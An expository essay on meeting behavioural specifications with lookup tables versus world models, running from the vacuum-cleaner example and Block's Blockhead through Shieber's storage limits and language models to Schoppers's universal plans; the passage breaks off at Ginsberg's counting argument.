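# Lookup tables and learned world models: two ways to meet a behavioural specification

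## Why a finite specification can always be met by a table

A lookup table is a set of condition-action rules with a separate stored entry for every case. Each rule names a situation and the action to take in it, such as "if the car in front brakes, brake". An agent here is anything that receives observations and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a rat. An agent that runs on a lookup table finds the entry for its present situation and carries out the action stored there, without working anything out. The main alternative is a generative model, an internal structure that produces predictions or answers for many cases, including new ones, from a smaller set of reusable parts. A printed multiplication table is a lookup table, while long multiplication is generative because it also handles numbers that aren't in the table. When the reusable parts describe how an environment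 changes, including in response to the agent's actions, the generative model is a world model.

The contrast between lookup tables and world models comes up in several largely unrelated fields. Philosophers have imagined giant tables to ask whether intelligent behaviour proves intelligence. In the late 1980s, roboticists argued about whether a robot with enough rules could do without planning. Aviation engineers have built a collision-avoidance system around a stored table, psychologists have disputed whether rats carry maps of their mazes, and machine learning researchers examine trained networks to see whether they have learned a table or a model. In all of these cases, if some agent can meet a finite list of required behaviours, then in principle a large enough table can meet it too. This doesn't settle whether anybody could build the table, or what a trained system contains.

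### A vacuum cleaner with two squares

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has an example small enough to write out in full. A robot vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. It can move left, move right or suck. In one version it has a dirt sensor but no location sensor, so there are two possible observations, clean and dirty. Moving into a wall leaves the robot where it was, sucking cleans the current square, and clean squares stay clean.

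The robot must now have both squares clean after three actions. It may start in either square, and at most one square is dirty at the start. This requirement is a behavioural specification, a statement of what an agent must do in given circumstances. It does not cover how the agent works inside. The horizon, the number of steps over which the specification applies, is three. A history is everything the agent has observed and done up to a given moment. A policy is the mapping from situations or histories to actions, however the agent implements it. The following policy meets the specification.

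| Observations so far | Action |
|---|---|
| dirty | suck |
| clean | right |
| clean, dirty | suck |
| clean, clean | left |
| clean, clean, dirty | suck |
| any other sequence | anything |

The least obvious row is the fourth, where the robot has tried to move right and still senses a clean floor. Either it has crossed from A to a clean B and the job is done, or it started in B and bumped into the wall. Moving left handles the second case and does no harm in the first.

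A robot with a world model could choose the same actions without storing them. It would hold the facts about walls and suction, keep track of which arrangements of dirt and location fit its observations so far, and search for actions that work in all of them. A third program sucks if the floor is dirty, and otherwise goes right on the first step and left afterwards. This program is shorter than the table but contains no model of anything, so compactness alone is poor evidence of a world model.

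### The argument and the row count

Let O be the finite set of possible observations, A the finite set of possible actions, and T the horizon. If some agent meets a behavioural specification over T steps, then a lookup table over histories also meets it.

We start with a deterministic agent, which always does the same thing after the same history. Its past observations determine its past actions, since the first observation fixes the first action, the first two observations fix the second, and so on. We can therefore index its policy by observation sequences alone. There are only finitely many sequences of length T or less, so we can list the agent's action after each one in a table.

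Suppose the table replaces the agent. At the first step, both would receive the same observation and take the same action. If they have acted alike up to some later step, the environment has received the same actions from each, so the next observation has the same probabilities in both cases. Whichever observation arrives, the table holds the action that the agent would have taken. By induction, the two produce the same observations and actions with the same probabilities through step T. Therefore, if the agent meets a specification that places no conditions on its internals, the table meets it too.

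There are |O| sequences of length one, |O|² of length two, and so on, so the number of rows is the sum of |O|^t for t from 1 to T. With two observations and three steps, that is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. The vacuum cleaner needs only five of those rows, and five others can never come up under the policy above (a square is never dirty at the step after its dirt is sucked up). There are 3¹⁴ ways to fill in the 14 rows with three actions, or 4,782,969 different deterministic policies.

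Each further step multiplies the table by roughly the number of observations. Ten observations and 20 steps give about 1.1 × 10²⁰ rows, which at one byte a row would fill some 110 million one-terabyte drives. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) states the general rule, that writing out a policy takes space exponential in the horizon. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an agent that cannot see the full state of its world.)

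The table needs a small change for agents that act partly at random. Their past actions no longer follow from their observations, so the keys must include both observations and actions, and each entry must hold a probability for every action instead of a single action. The 14 rows become 2 + 12 + 72 = 86. As *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) notes, this form also covers an agent that picks one deterministic policy at random before it starts. The change is often unnecessary. If the specification requires only the highest possible expected reward, some deterministic policy always achieves it, a standard result that *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) recalls. Randomness is needed when the specification requires it, for instance by demanding that an opponent be unable to predict the next move.

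### Where the argument stops

The claim covers only specifications that some agent can meet, and some specifications are impossible for any agent. For example, no policy can guarantee that the vacuum cleaner reaches the other square on its first move, wherever it starts, because a clean floor gives the same observation in A as in B. Russell and Norvig describe a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. A specification that required him to do whatever turns out best would require him to foresee the future.

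Without a bound on the horizon, the list of histories never ends and the argument fails. For example, no finite table can list the sum of every pair of whole numbers. But an endless task can still have a finite table when the right action depends on only a few things. If the vacuum cleaner gets its location sensor back, it can keep cleaning for ever with a table of four rows, one for each square when clean and one for each when dirty.

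Continuous inputs raise a similar difficulty. A temperature can take infinitely many values, so it must be rounded before a table can use it. If the sensor rounds to whole degrees, the table cannot meet a specification that demands different actions at 20.1 and 20.4 degrees. Finer rounding restores the distinction but increases the number of possible observations. Digital sensors already round their readings, so the argument formally applies to them, but the tables can be impractically large. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for one hour of driving with a single video camera would need more than 10 to the power of 250 billion entries. For chess they estimate at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms.

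Some specifications also mention memory, speed or inner workings. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), separate the policy, an abstract mapping, from the program that runs on a particular machine. They call a policy feasible for that machine only if some program produces each action when it is due. A chess program may find the perfect move by exhaustive search and still lose on time. Memory limits can also make a policy infeasible. Their example is a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits, which can hold at most 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. An agent with two observations, two actions and a horizon of 26 steps has 2²⁷ − 2 rows to fill, and so 2 to the power of 2²⁷ − 2 possible policies. Almost none of those policies has a program that fits in the machine, whether the program is a table, a world model or something else. Generative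 models save space only where the required behaviour has regularities they can exploit, and most conceivable behaviour has none.

Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, argues that watching an animal or machine from outside cannot settle its architecture, since infinitely many architectures could produce the same lifetime of behaviour. Knowing a program's length as well can narrow the possibilities. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a February 2025 post by Alfred Harwood, considers a sealed box that answers questions correctly. A program that computes the answers has a fixed length however many questions it is asked, while a table needs an entry for every question it gets right. For n questions and answers that are all different from one another, Harwood calculates that the table needs at least 2n × log₂(2n) bits. A million such pairs need about 5.2 megabytes, so a one-megabyte program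 that gets them all right is not a table, though it might compute some other function that happens to agree on the million cases tested. With few questions, the table may be the shorter program.

Readers of the post objected that the line between the two is blurred, because most real programs mix calculation with lookup. Harwood accepted that hybrids exist and gave the example of a function that depends only on the last digit of a number. A program can calculate that digit and then look up the result among ten stored answers. This program uses the fact that only the last digit matters, which a list of every number and its answer does not, and it will also be right for numbers that nobody tested. Correct behaviour on cases that were neither stored nor met in training is called generalisation, and it is the main practical reason to care which kind of program one has.

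### Tables over observations and tables over histories

The argument concerns tables whose keys are whole histories. Many tables used in practice are keyed only by the current observation, and these can do much less. For the vacuum cleaner without a location sensor, such a table has two rows. "Dirty" gets "suck", and "clean" must get one fixed action. If that action is "right", the robot fails whenever it starts in a clean B with dirt in A. If it is "left", the robot fails in the mirror-image case, and if it is "suck", the robot never moves. Flipping a coin between left and right helps, but when the dirt is in the other square, the robot finishes within three steps only three times out of four, and the specification requires it to do so every time.

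When some facts about the environment are hidden, the best policy generally depends on the entire history, as *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* points out. *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) compares agents that respond to the present state alone, to the last k states and actions, or to the entire history. A table over the last k steps grows exponentially in k but stays practical while k is small. A task that an agent with perfect recall can carry out may be impossible for any agent that responds to the present state alone.

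Another way to shorten the keys is to store a few bits of memory alongside the current observation. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) observes that a policy with enough finite memory can reproduce any history-dependent policy over a finite horizon. For the vacuum cleaner one bit is enough, recording whether it has tried to move yet, and 14 rows shrink to four. (Belief states, which assign a probability to each possible hidden state, carry this idea much further.)

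Small changes to the task can matter more than any of this. If the vacuum cleaner can take four actions instead of three, the fixed sequence right, suck, left, suck cleans both squares from any start without a sensor. This list of four actions replaces the full history table for four steps, which has 30 rows. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, calls such a list a straight-line plan. The row count measures how many histories an agent could meet, which can be far more than the number of distinctions it needs to make.

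### Who fills in the table

The proof produced its table by copying an agent that already met the specification, so it doesn't show how to build one from scratch. Russell and Norvig say that tables fail partly because of storage, but also because a designer would not have time to write the entries, no agent could learn them all from experience, and the designer would have no guidance on how to fill in even a table of manageable size. Laurence and colleagues make the last point precise by showing that even a short table can be hard to find. They study environments whose response can depend on what happened earlier, and ask whether a table with one action per state can reach a given goal within a fixed number of steps. Even when every action has a predictable result, this question is NP-complete, which means computer scientists believe it has no efficient general solution.

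Evolution is one possible source of such a table. Sloman grants that purely reactive mechanisms could in principle do everything a planning mind does, but argues that they would need a far longer evolution, in more varied circumstances, and a far larger brain to store the results. He thinks the time and brain size needed for a human-like system of this kind are probably too large for the physical universe. The row counts above make his claim about storage believable, but his claim about evolutionary time is harder to check.

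Planning is the other relevant way to produce a table, and its usual setting is the Markov decision process. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, describe this as a set of states, a set of actions, rewards that express what behaviour is desirable, and transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. In the basic form, the agent can see the state.

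Suppose the vacuum cleaner can see its location and all the dirt, but its wheels slip one time in ten, so that "right" from A leads to B with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in A with probability 0.1. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backwards from the end. Write V(s, n) for the best achievable chance of finishing with both squares clean, from state s with n steps left. Then

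V(s, n) = the largest value, over actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, n − 1),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and V(s, 0) is 1 if both squares are clean and 0 otherwise. (Where rewards arrive along the way, the equation adds them in at each step.) Put the robot in a clean A with dirt in B. With one step left its chance is 0, since it cannot both move and suck. With two steps left it is 0.9. With three steps left the robot has time for a second attempt if its wheels slip, and the chance rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

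The calculation also yields a best action for each of the eight states and each number of remaining steps, which makes a table of 24 entries. The planner needed a world model, here the transition probabilities, to compute those entries, but the robot can act from the finished table without one. The entries are fixed before the robot starts, so if the floor becomes more slippery, somebody has to plan again and replace them. An agent that plans as it goes can instead change one number in its model and derive new actions from it.

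When the transition probabilities are unknown, the entries have to come from experience. An agent can learn values or habits by trial and error and act on them directly (model-free choice), or it can learn a world model and compute its actions from that (model-based choice). In modern systems the learner is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A transformer is a neural network for sequences such as text or lists of moves. It builds up an internal set of numbers for each position using information from other positions, often only the earlier ones, and is commonly trained to predict the next item.

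Nobody writes table rows or a world model into a network of this sort, so researchers have to find out by experiment what it has acquired. One common tool is the linear probe, a linear function that researchers fit to a network's internal activity to test whether the activity carries a given piece of information. Given a network trained to run the vacuum cleaner without its location sensor, a researcher could fit a probe to recover the robot's square from the network's internal activity, then check the probe on runs not used in the fitting. Success would show that the information is present in an easily readable form. To find out whether the network uses it to choose actions, the researcher would have to alter the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

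## A machine that stores every conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Many people have since treated a pass as proof of intelligence. Ned Block argued against this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that passes the test using only a lookup table of conversations. Philosophers usually call this machine Blockhead.

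Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already remarked in passing, in 1956, that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the ordinary sense of the word. Block later worked out how such a machine would run, identified the view of intelligence it refutes, and answered many objections.

### The definition under attack

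Block argues against a form of behaviourism, the view that mental life consists in how a creature behaves or would behave. He begins by revising Turing's test, because human judges are unreliable. They might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, and simple programs fool them easily.

His example of a simple program is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966 and which imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It looks for key words and ranks them, so a message containing both "father" and "everybody" gets one of the replies for "father". It swaps "you" and "I" to turn the user's statement into a question. It also saves some sentences containing "my" and returns to one of them when a later message has no key word. If nothing else applies, it uses a stock reply. These are condition-action rules, but each one covers an unlimited number of sentences, so ELIZA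 needs very little storage. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private, but a user who deliberately probes the program usually exposes it quickly.

Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He supposes that somebody has defined what makes a reply "sensible" in its context. On the view he wants to refute, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of verbal inputs. Because the definition requires only a capacity, it avoids some familiar counterexamples. A paralysed person gives no replies, and a clever person may pretend to be stupid, but both have the capacity to reply sensibly.

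Block opposes this behavioural specification and defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He does not require the processing to resemble ours, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. His argument needs only one clear case in which the behaviour meets the specification but the processing is too simple to count as intelligent.

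### Strings and trees

A typable string, in Block's terms, is a series of sentences that a person could type one after another in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many typable strings. A sensible string is a typable string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. Suppose the judge goes first and the two sides alternate, one sentence at a time. Then every even-numbered sentence must be a sensible reply to what came before it, while the odd-numbered ones can be anything. (If the judge asks for some nonsense, nonsense is a sensible reply.)

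Block imagines a large, clever team with a very large grant writing out all the sensible strings. To keep the replies consistent, the writers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every stored string that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds every string that begins with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

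The process continues until the hour is over. A second version stores a tree instead of a list. For each possible opening sentence, the writers supply one reply. For each possible response to that reply, they supply one more, and so on down each branch.

For example, suppose there are only ten possible sentences, three of them are sensible replies at any point, and each side speaks twice. The list has 10 × 3 × 10 × 3 = 900 strings. The tree needs 10 replies for the first turn and 100 for the second, or 110 in all. The tree is the history table of the previous section, with the judge's sentences as the observations.

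Both versions have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge may type within the hour. Block concludes that they satisfy the definition but have "the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the writers thought of it and put it there. Block compares the case to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

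Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. The comparison can suggest that the problem is borrowed intelligence, but he holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its tapes without any writers. He admits that he cannot say exactly what richer processing would consist of, but he doesn't think he needs to. One could likewise reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition.

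Because each key is the whole conversation so far, the machine can also appear to learn during the conversation. A judge might mention her name, or teach the machine a game with invented rules, and then test it twenty minutes later. The tree has a separate branch for every name and every game she could have described, with the right replies further down. It has no branches for events outside the conversation. Block considers the objection that the machine wouldn't know the latest news. He replies that an intelligent castaway wouldn't either, and that the writers could reprogram the machine periodically, though they would then be the ones learning the news and rewriting the table.

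### The size of the table

Block estimates the number of strings. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues had put the number of grammatical 20-word English sentences at about 10³⁰, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A tree needs entries only for what the judge might type, so if the judge contributes 50 sentences, it has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

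Real judges can also type ungrammatical or meaningless messages. Drew McDermott's *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2013) allows them up to 500 characters a turn, which gives about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages. If judges must build their messages mostly from the 10,000 most common words, about 3 × 10³⁶⁷ remain. Fifty turns then give more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ branches. McDermott's own total, 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, is a little low for these figures. The table must also store the timing of its replies, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

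Block's main answer to the size problem is that his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. The view he attacks defines intelligence, just as "an unmarried man" defines a bachelor, and a single coherent counterexample refutes a definition even if nobody could build it. A defender could instead call the view a law of human psychology. Block replies that the machine would at worst break laws of physics, such as limits on how much information fits into a given space. A world with different physics could still contain people with our psychology, and in that world the machine would be a counterexample to the supposed law.

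Block also suggests that some version of the machine might be physically possible. If matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, a small tape could hold an unlimited amount. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words. People in long conversations get bored, misread things and ramble, so a machine that did only as well as most people might manage with "a relatively small number of trees" plus tricks like ELIZA's. Block accepts that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but he thinks they might postpone it for long enough.

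McDermott objects that this last suggestion changes the subject. Suppose the judge gives her name and says she will ask for it later. A programmer can replace all the branches that differ only in the name with one branch and a memory slot for the name. This saves a lot of space, but a program that tracks names, topics and the thread of a conversation well enough to pass would need solutions to hard research problems in language and reasoning. Starting out as a table would not make such a program trivial. McDermott is right that the hybrid needs its own argument, because Block's verdict depends on how little the machine does with each message, and every trick that saves storage makes it do more.

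### Longer tests and narrower definitions

The machine works only if its makers know how long the test will last, so an examiner could defeat it by choosing the length at random, with no upper limit. Block replies that if intelligence required success at every length, humans would not be intelligent either, since few could pass a test lasting ninety years and none could pass one lasting five hundred.

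A more careful objector might distinguish what people can do in practice from what their mental mechanisms could do under ideal conditions. Linguists commonly hold that speakers could understand sentences of any length if not for distraction, limited memory and death. Without those limits, a person could presumably carry on a conversation forever, while the table would still run out. Block concedes this. But to describe the ideal conditions, the objector has to separate the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation. Block says that by appealing to these inner workings, the objector has already accepted psychologism.

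The objector might try to avoid this by imagining only that people never die except by accident. But human memory is finite, so an ageless person who couldn't erase old memories would eventually run out of memory and stop making sense. If people could erase memories, and could hold, say, two hundred years of conversation, writers could join the ends of the stored strings into loops a thousand years long. The machine would repeat itself, but no human judge would remember the earlier round.

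These replies defend Block's conclusion about the definition, but the concession about ideal conditions points to a real difference between tables and generative models. With extra memory, a program that computes its replies can continue for longer using the same rules, while a table also needs someone to write new entries.

Another amendment comes from artificial intelligence research. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. At the urging of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Block considers defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids this explosion. He responds first that this is again a condition on inner processing. He then argues that if the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of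 his machine might qualify, but if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not, because our own mental processes may only postpone it.

Block also doubts that the amendment excludes every unintelligent machine. He imagines a computer that holds the position, speed and charge of every particle in your body and calculates your replies from the laws of physics. Its workload does not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks this machine is "arguably" unintelligent too, and he suggests the same of machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychology. He is right to be more tentative about these cases than about the table, because the particle simulator contains a detailed generative model of a thinking person, and calling its processing too elementary would be implausible. In a 2002 exchange with the computer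 scientist Stuart Shieber, Block conceded that his earlier remarks about the psychological simulator went too far.

### Shieber's physical limit

Shieber (2007) defends a version of the amendment in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Block's machine needs only one step per sentence to find a reply in its tree, but its storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber therefore rules out methods whose storage grows this way. He argues that this restriction is not arbitrary, because it amounts to requiring that the machine has not memorised its replies. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and asks how long a test it could pass in the actual universe.

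The calculation depends on the number of different conversations that fit into a given time. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. At 200 words a minute, speech therefore carries 5 × 200 / 60 ≈ 16.7 bits a second. A stretch of talk that carries b bits is one of about 2ᵇ possibilities, and the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each of them. A store of N bits can therefore last for at most

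t = log₂ N / 16.7 seconds.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber applies this to the largest store he can justify. He assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Any attempt to store information more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He fills a sphere 13.8 billion light years in diameter with such bits, which gives about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ of them. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and 610 / 16.7 is about 36.6 seconds. (Shieber's calculation contains a slip in converting Planck lengths to metres. Correcting it changes the result to about 36.4 seconds.)

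A store of that size would be useless in practice because signals from its outer parts would take billions of years to arrive. In a test of 36.5 seconds, only storage within 36.5 light seconds could affect the replies. A sphere of that radius holds enough for a test of only 27.2 seconds, and a shorter test leaves less storage within reach. Repeating the calculation gives a limit of 27.1 seconds, which no longer depends on the size or age of the universe. Shieber also does calculations for several smaller stores.

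| Store | Longest test (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Universe-sized, one bit per Planck volume, ignoring signal travel | 36.6 |
| The same density, allowing a one-way signal | 27.1 |
| The same density, allowing one round trip | 26.9 |
| The same density, radius of the Earth | 25.2 |
| The same density, radius of one mile | 23.1 |
| One terabit per cubic centimetre, radius of one mile | 5.6 |

The last store holds about 1.7 × 10²⁸ bits, which is still enormous by ordinary standards, but it runs out after 94 bits of conversation, or 19 words. The times in the table differ so little because each extra second of speech multiplies the required storage by about 100,000. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds to the first figure. An hour of speech at this rate carries 60,000 bits and would need a store of about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ bits. Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings would last about five minutes at this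 rate, because he assumed fewer words in the hour and less variety among them.

The formula counts everything that both sides say, which works against Block because the tree version branches only when the judge speaks. If the judge does half the talking, the limits on conversation length roughly double, but the universe-sized store still covers little more than a minute.

These results refute most of Block's suggestion that his machine might be physically possible. Shieber answers the idea of infinitely divisible matter with the holographic principle, a result from the study of quantum gravity that limits the information in a region according to its surface area, however finely its matter divides. On that basis, the limit falls to about 18 seconds once signal travel time is included. The calculation assumes a separate entry for every conversation, so it does not cover Block's hybrid of stored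 trees and tricks. It also does not affect the particle simulator, whose storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the test.

The limit also leaves Block's central claim intact. Shieber agrees that a lookup table could in principle pass the Turing test, and that passing therefore does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that in the actual universe a pass can still show that a machine isn't relying on memorised replies, which is a fact about its inner workings. Block could accept this, because his view that inner workings matter is compatible with behaviour sometimes revealing them. Shieber also notes that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed where Block's fails.

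### Is the machine really stupid?

Most of the debate assumes that the table is unintelligent and asks what follows. In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that it is unintelligent, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes. He concludes that the example actually supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

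This reply needs a behavioural fault other than a bad answer during the test, because Block stipulates that the machine gives none. One candidate is the sudden end of the machine's abilities after an hour. Another is its failure to respond to anything that happens outside the conversation. Block answers both, with his comparison to human mortality and his castaway example, but his answers concern whether intelligence requires these abilities. They don't show that the table and a normal speaker behave alike in every respect. If intelligence consists partly in how a speaker would behave outside the test, then Block's example doesn't rule out a behaviourism that uses a wider specification.

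McDermott questions the verdict. Suppose scientists one day write a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. It reads a message, works out a reply using its store of beliefs, updates those beliefs and waits for the next message. There are finitely many possible first messages, so a compiler (a program that translates and streamlines other programs) could write a separate branch for each one. Within a branch the message is fixed, so the compiler can calculate the reply in advance and keep only that. It then does the same for every possible second message, and so on until the hour is up. Eventually the compiler can remove the beliefs, because the stored replies already reflect all their effects, and the resulting program is equivalent to Block's table.

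Each of these steps preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which intelligence would disappear. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table, which he regards as an optimised mind with a short life.

A gradual series of changes can still make a large difference, even if no single step does. The finished table cannot continue into a second hour, as the original program could. The compiler has also done all the work of relating Aunt Bertha's beliefs to the judge's messages before the judge arrives. As with the vacuum cleaner's planned table, the entries come from a model that the finished table no longer contains, so a table's size and format reveal little about its origin. Whether the finished table has a mind depends on whether thinking can be completed before the conversation begins, and intuitions about a table this large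 are a weak guide to that.

### What a finite number of tests can show

Block's table covers every conversation possible within its hour. Aaron Sloman's *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985) discusses a more ordinary huge table, whose programmer had the foresight to anticipate all the questions we actually ask. It would pass our tests but might then produce "nasty surprises", because no finite set of tests can establish that a machine has the abilities needed for a wider range of possible tests. Countless statements about what we would do in other circumstances are true of us but false of such a machine, so we would be unwise to rely on it without knowing why it has worked so far. Sloman thinks the same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to less rigid programs.

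His point is about evidence, while Block's was about the meaning of a word. It also doesn't depend on physical limits, because a table of a thousand anticipated questions is easy to build. Shieber's storage limit can rule out such a small table only if the examiner has some reason to think the machine would also have handled questions it was never asked.

Shieber uses random sampling to supply that reason. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of messages. An examiner draws k sequences at random and passes the machine if it handles at least three quarters of them. The chance that the machine passes by luck is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the machine can handle more than half of all possible sequences, including untested ones. The storage limit then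 applies, because a table that covers only half of all conversations can handle conversations just one bit, or 0.06 seconds, longer than a table of the same size that covers them all.

*Understanding Understanding* (2024) takes a similar approach for language models. It defines understanding a subject as being able to answer a set of questions about it satisfactorily. Such sets are usually far too large to ask in full, and often infinite, so the paper calculates how many questions an examiner needs to sample. It also points out that an explanation can replace many answers, because it covers similar questions that the examiner didn't ask.

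Sampling answers Sloman only for the range of cases the examiner draws from. If all the questions come from one domain, success is little evidence of how the machine would do in another, and nobody has a practical way to draw evenly from all possible conversations. The machine must also have no advance knowledge of the questions. Shieber therefore warns that a transcript of a successful test proves nothing to an outsider, who cannot tell whether the examiner kept to topics the program was known to handle well.

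### Blockhead and language models

Language models, the neural networks behind modern chatbots, have revived interest in the argument because they converse sensibly and their training text contains so many ready-made answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) begins with Blockhead for this reason, and reports a consensus among philosophers that such a system would not count as intelligent.

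Shieber's formula shows that no language model is a complete table of conversations. A network with a trillion adjustable weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is enough for a complete table only of conversations up to about nine words long. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a numerical score that also takes storage size into account. A table with m entries of b bits each scores log₂ m / (mb). A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits scores about 0.001, and larger tables score closer to zero, however convincing their output. Like the amended definitions Block discussed, the score depends on what is inside the machine as well as what it does.

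The more serious comparison is between language models and an incomplete table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says sceptics picture the models as practical approximations to Blockhead that rely on statistics about short runs of words or on a wider collection of shallow rules. Such a system would be closer to Block's hybrid of stored trees and ELIZA-style tricks than to his original machine, and a storage calculation cannot rule it out. The paper argues that studies of the models' internal computations make this picture "increasingly untenable".

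*Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a times table that stops at 12 × 12 fails on 13 × 12. Testing a language model this way is difficult because the examiner needs to know which questions and answers were in the training text. A correct answer to 13 × 12 is no evidence of calculation if that sum was in the training text.

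## Robots that react by rule: the dispute over universal plans

Until the mid-1980s, researchers who wanted a robot to act sensibly usually had it plan. A classical planner receives a description of the present situation, a goal, and a list of what each action requires and changes. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal, and the robot then carries it out. This works badly when things other than the robot change the world. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, argued that a robot can follow a plan blindly, without checking that each step has worked, only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings.

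Programmers could already make robots respond to changes, but they had to write the responses by hand. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed generating them automatically. His "universal plan" fixes a response to every situation the designers anticipate, so the robot doesn't have to stop and replan when something goes wrong. Unlike Block's conversation machine, which responds to the whole history, it responds only to the present situation, so the robot's sensors must reveal everything relevant.

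### Building and running a universal plan

Marcel Schoppers illustrated his method with a robot arm that must build a tower with block A on B and B on C. A baby at the same table might flatten the tower, snatch blocks from the robot's hand or throw them at it, but the robot must not touch the baby or snatch anything back. *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, Schoppers's 1995 patent on a later version of the method, shows how the planner works backwards from the goal.

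To get block A onto block B, the robot must lower its arm. First, B must be clear, the gripper must be holding A, and the gripper must be over B. Each of these conditions becomes a goal with its own action and conditions. For example, to get the gripper around a block, the robot must first clear the block, then open the gripper wide, then move above the block. The result is a tree of goals. A goal matters only while it is false, so at any point in the tree the planner can assume that all the goals above that point are false. If this implies that a condition already holds, the planner can end the branch.

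Some goals also interfere with each other. If the robot puts A on B first, it cannot then put B on C, because it can lift only one block at a time. The planner therefore adds a rule that B must go onto C first.

The robot runs the plan by repeating a short cycle:

1. It reads its sensors.
2. It traces down the tree from the main goal until it finds an unmet goal whose conditions all hold.
3. It carries out the action for that goal and returns to step 1.

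If the baby snatches block A in mid-air, the next sensor reading shows that the gripper is empty, and the tree leads to the actions for picking A up. If the baby builds the tower itself, the robot has nothing left to do. The designers don't need a separate rule for each kind of interference, because only the resulting arrangement of blocks matters.

A universal plan is a policy that a planner derives from a world model. The version in Schoppers (1989), *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, keeps much of the model's structure and does not have a separate row for each arrangement of the world. Schoppers points out that the action descriptions alone let the robot find something to do in most situations, though it may have to search and may choose badly. He calls this "muddling along". The planner improves on it by adding rules in advance.

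### Ginsberg's counting argument

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately. He argued that such plans would usually be too large to store, even if somebody else had already worked out all the responses.

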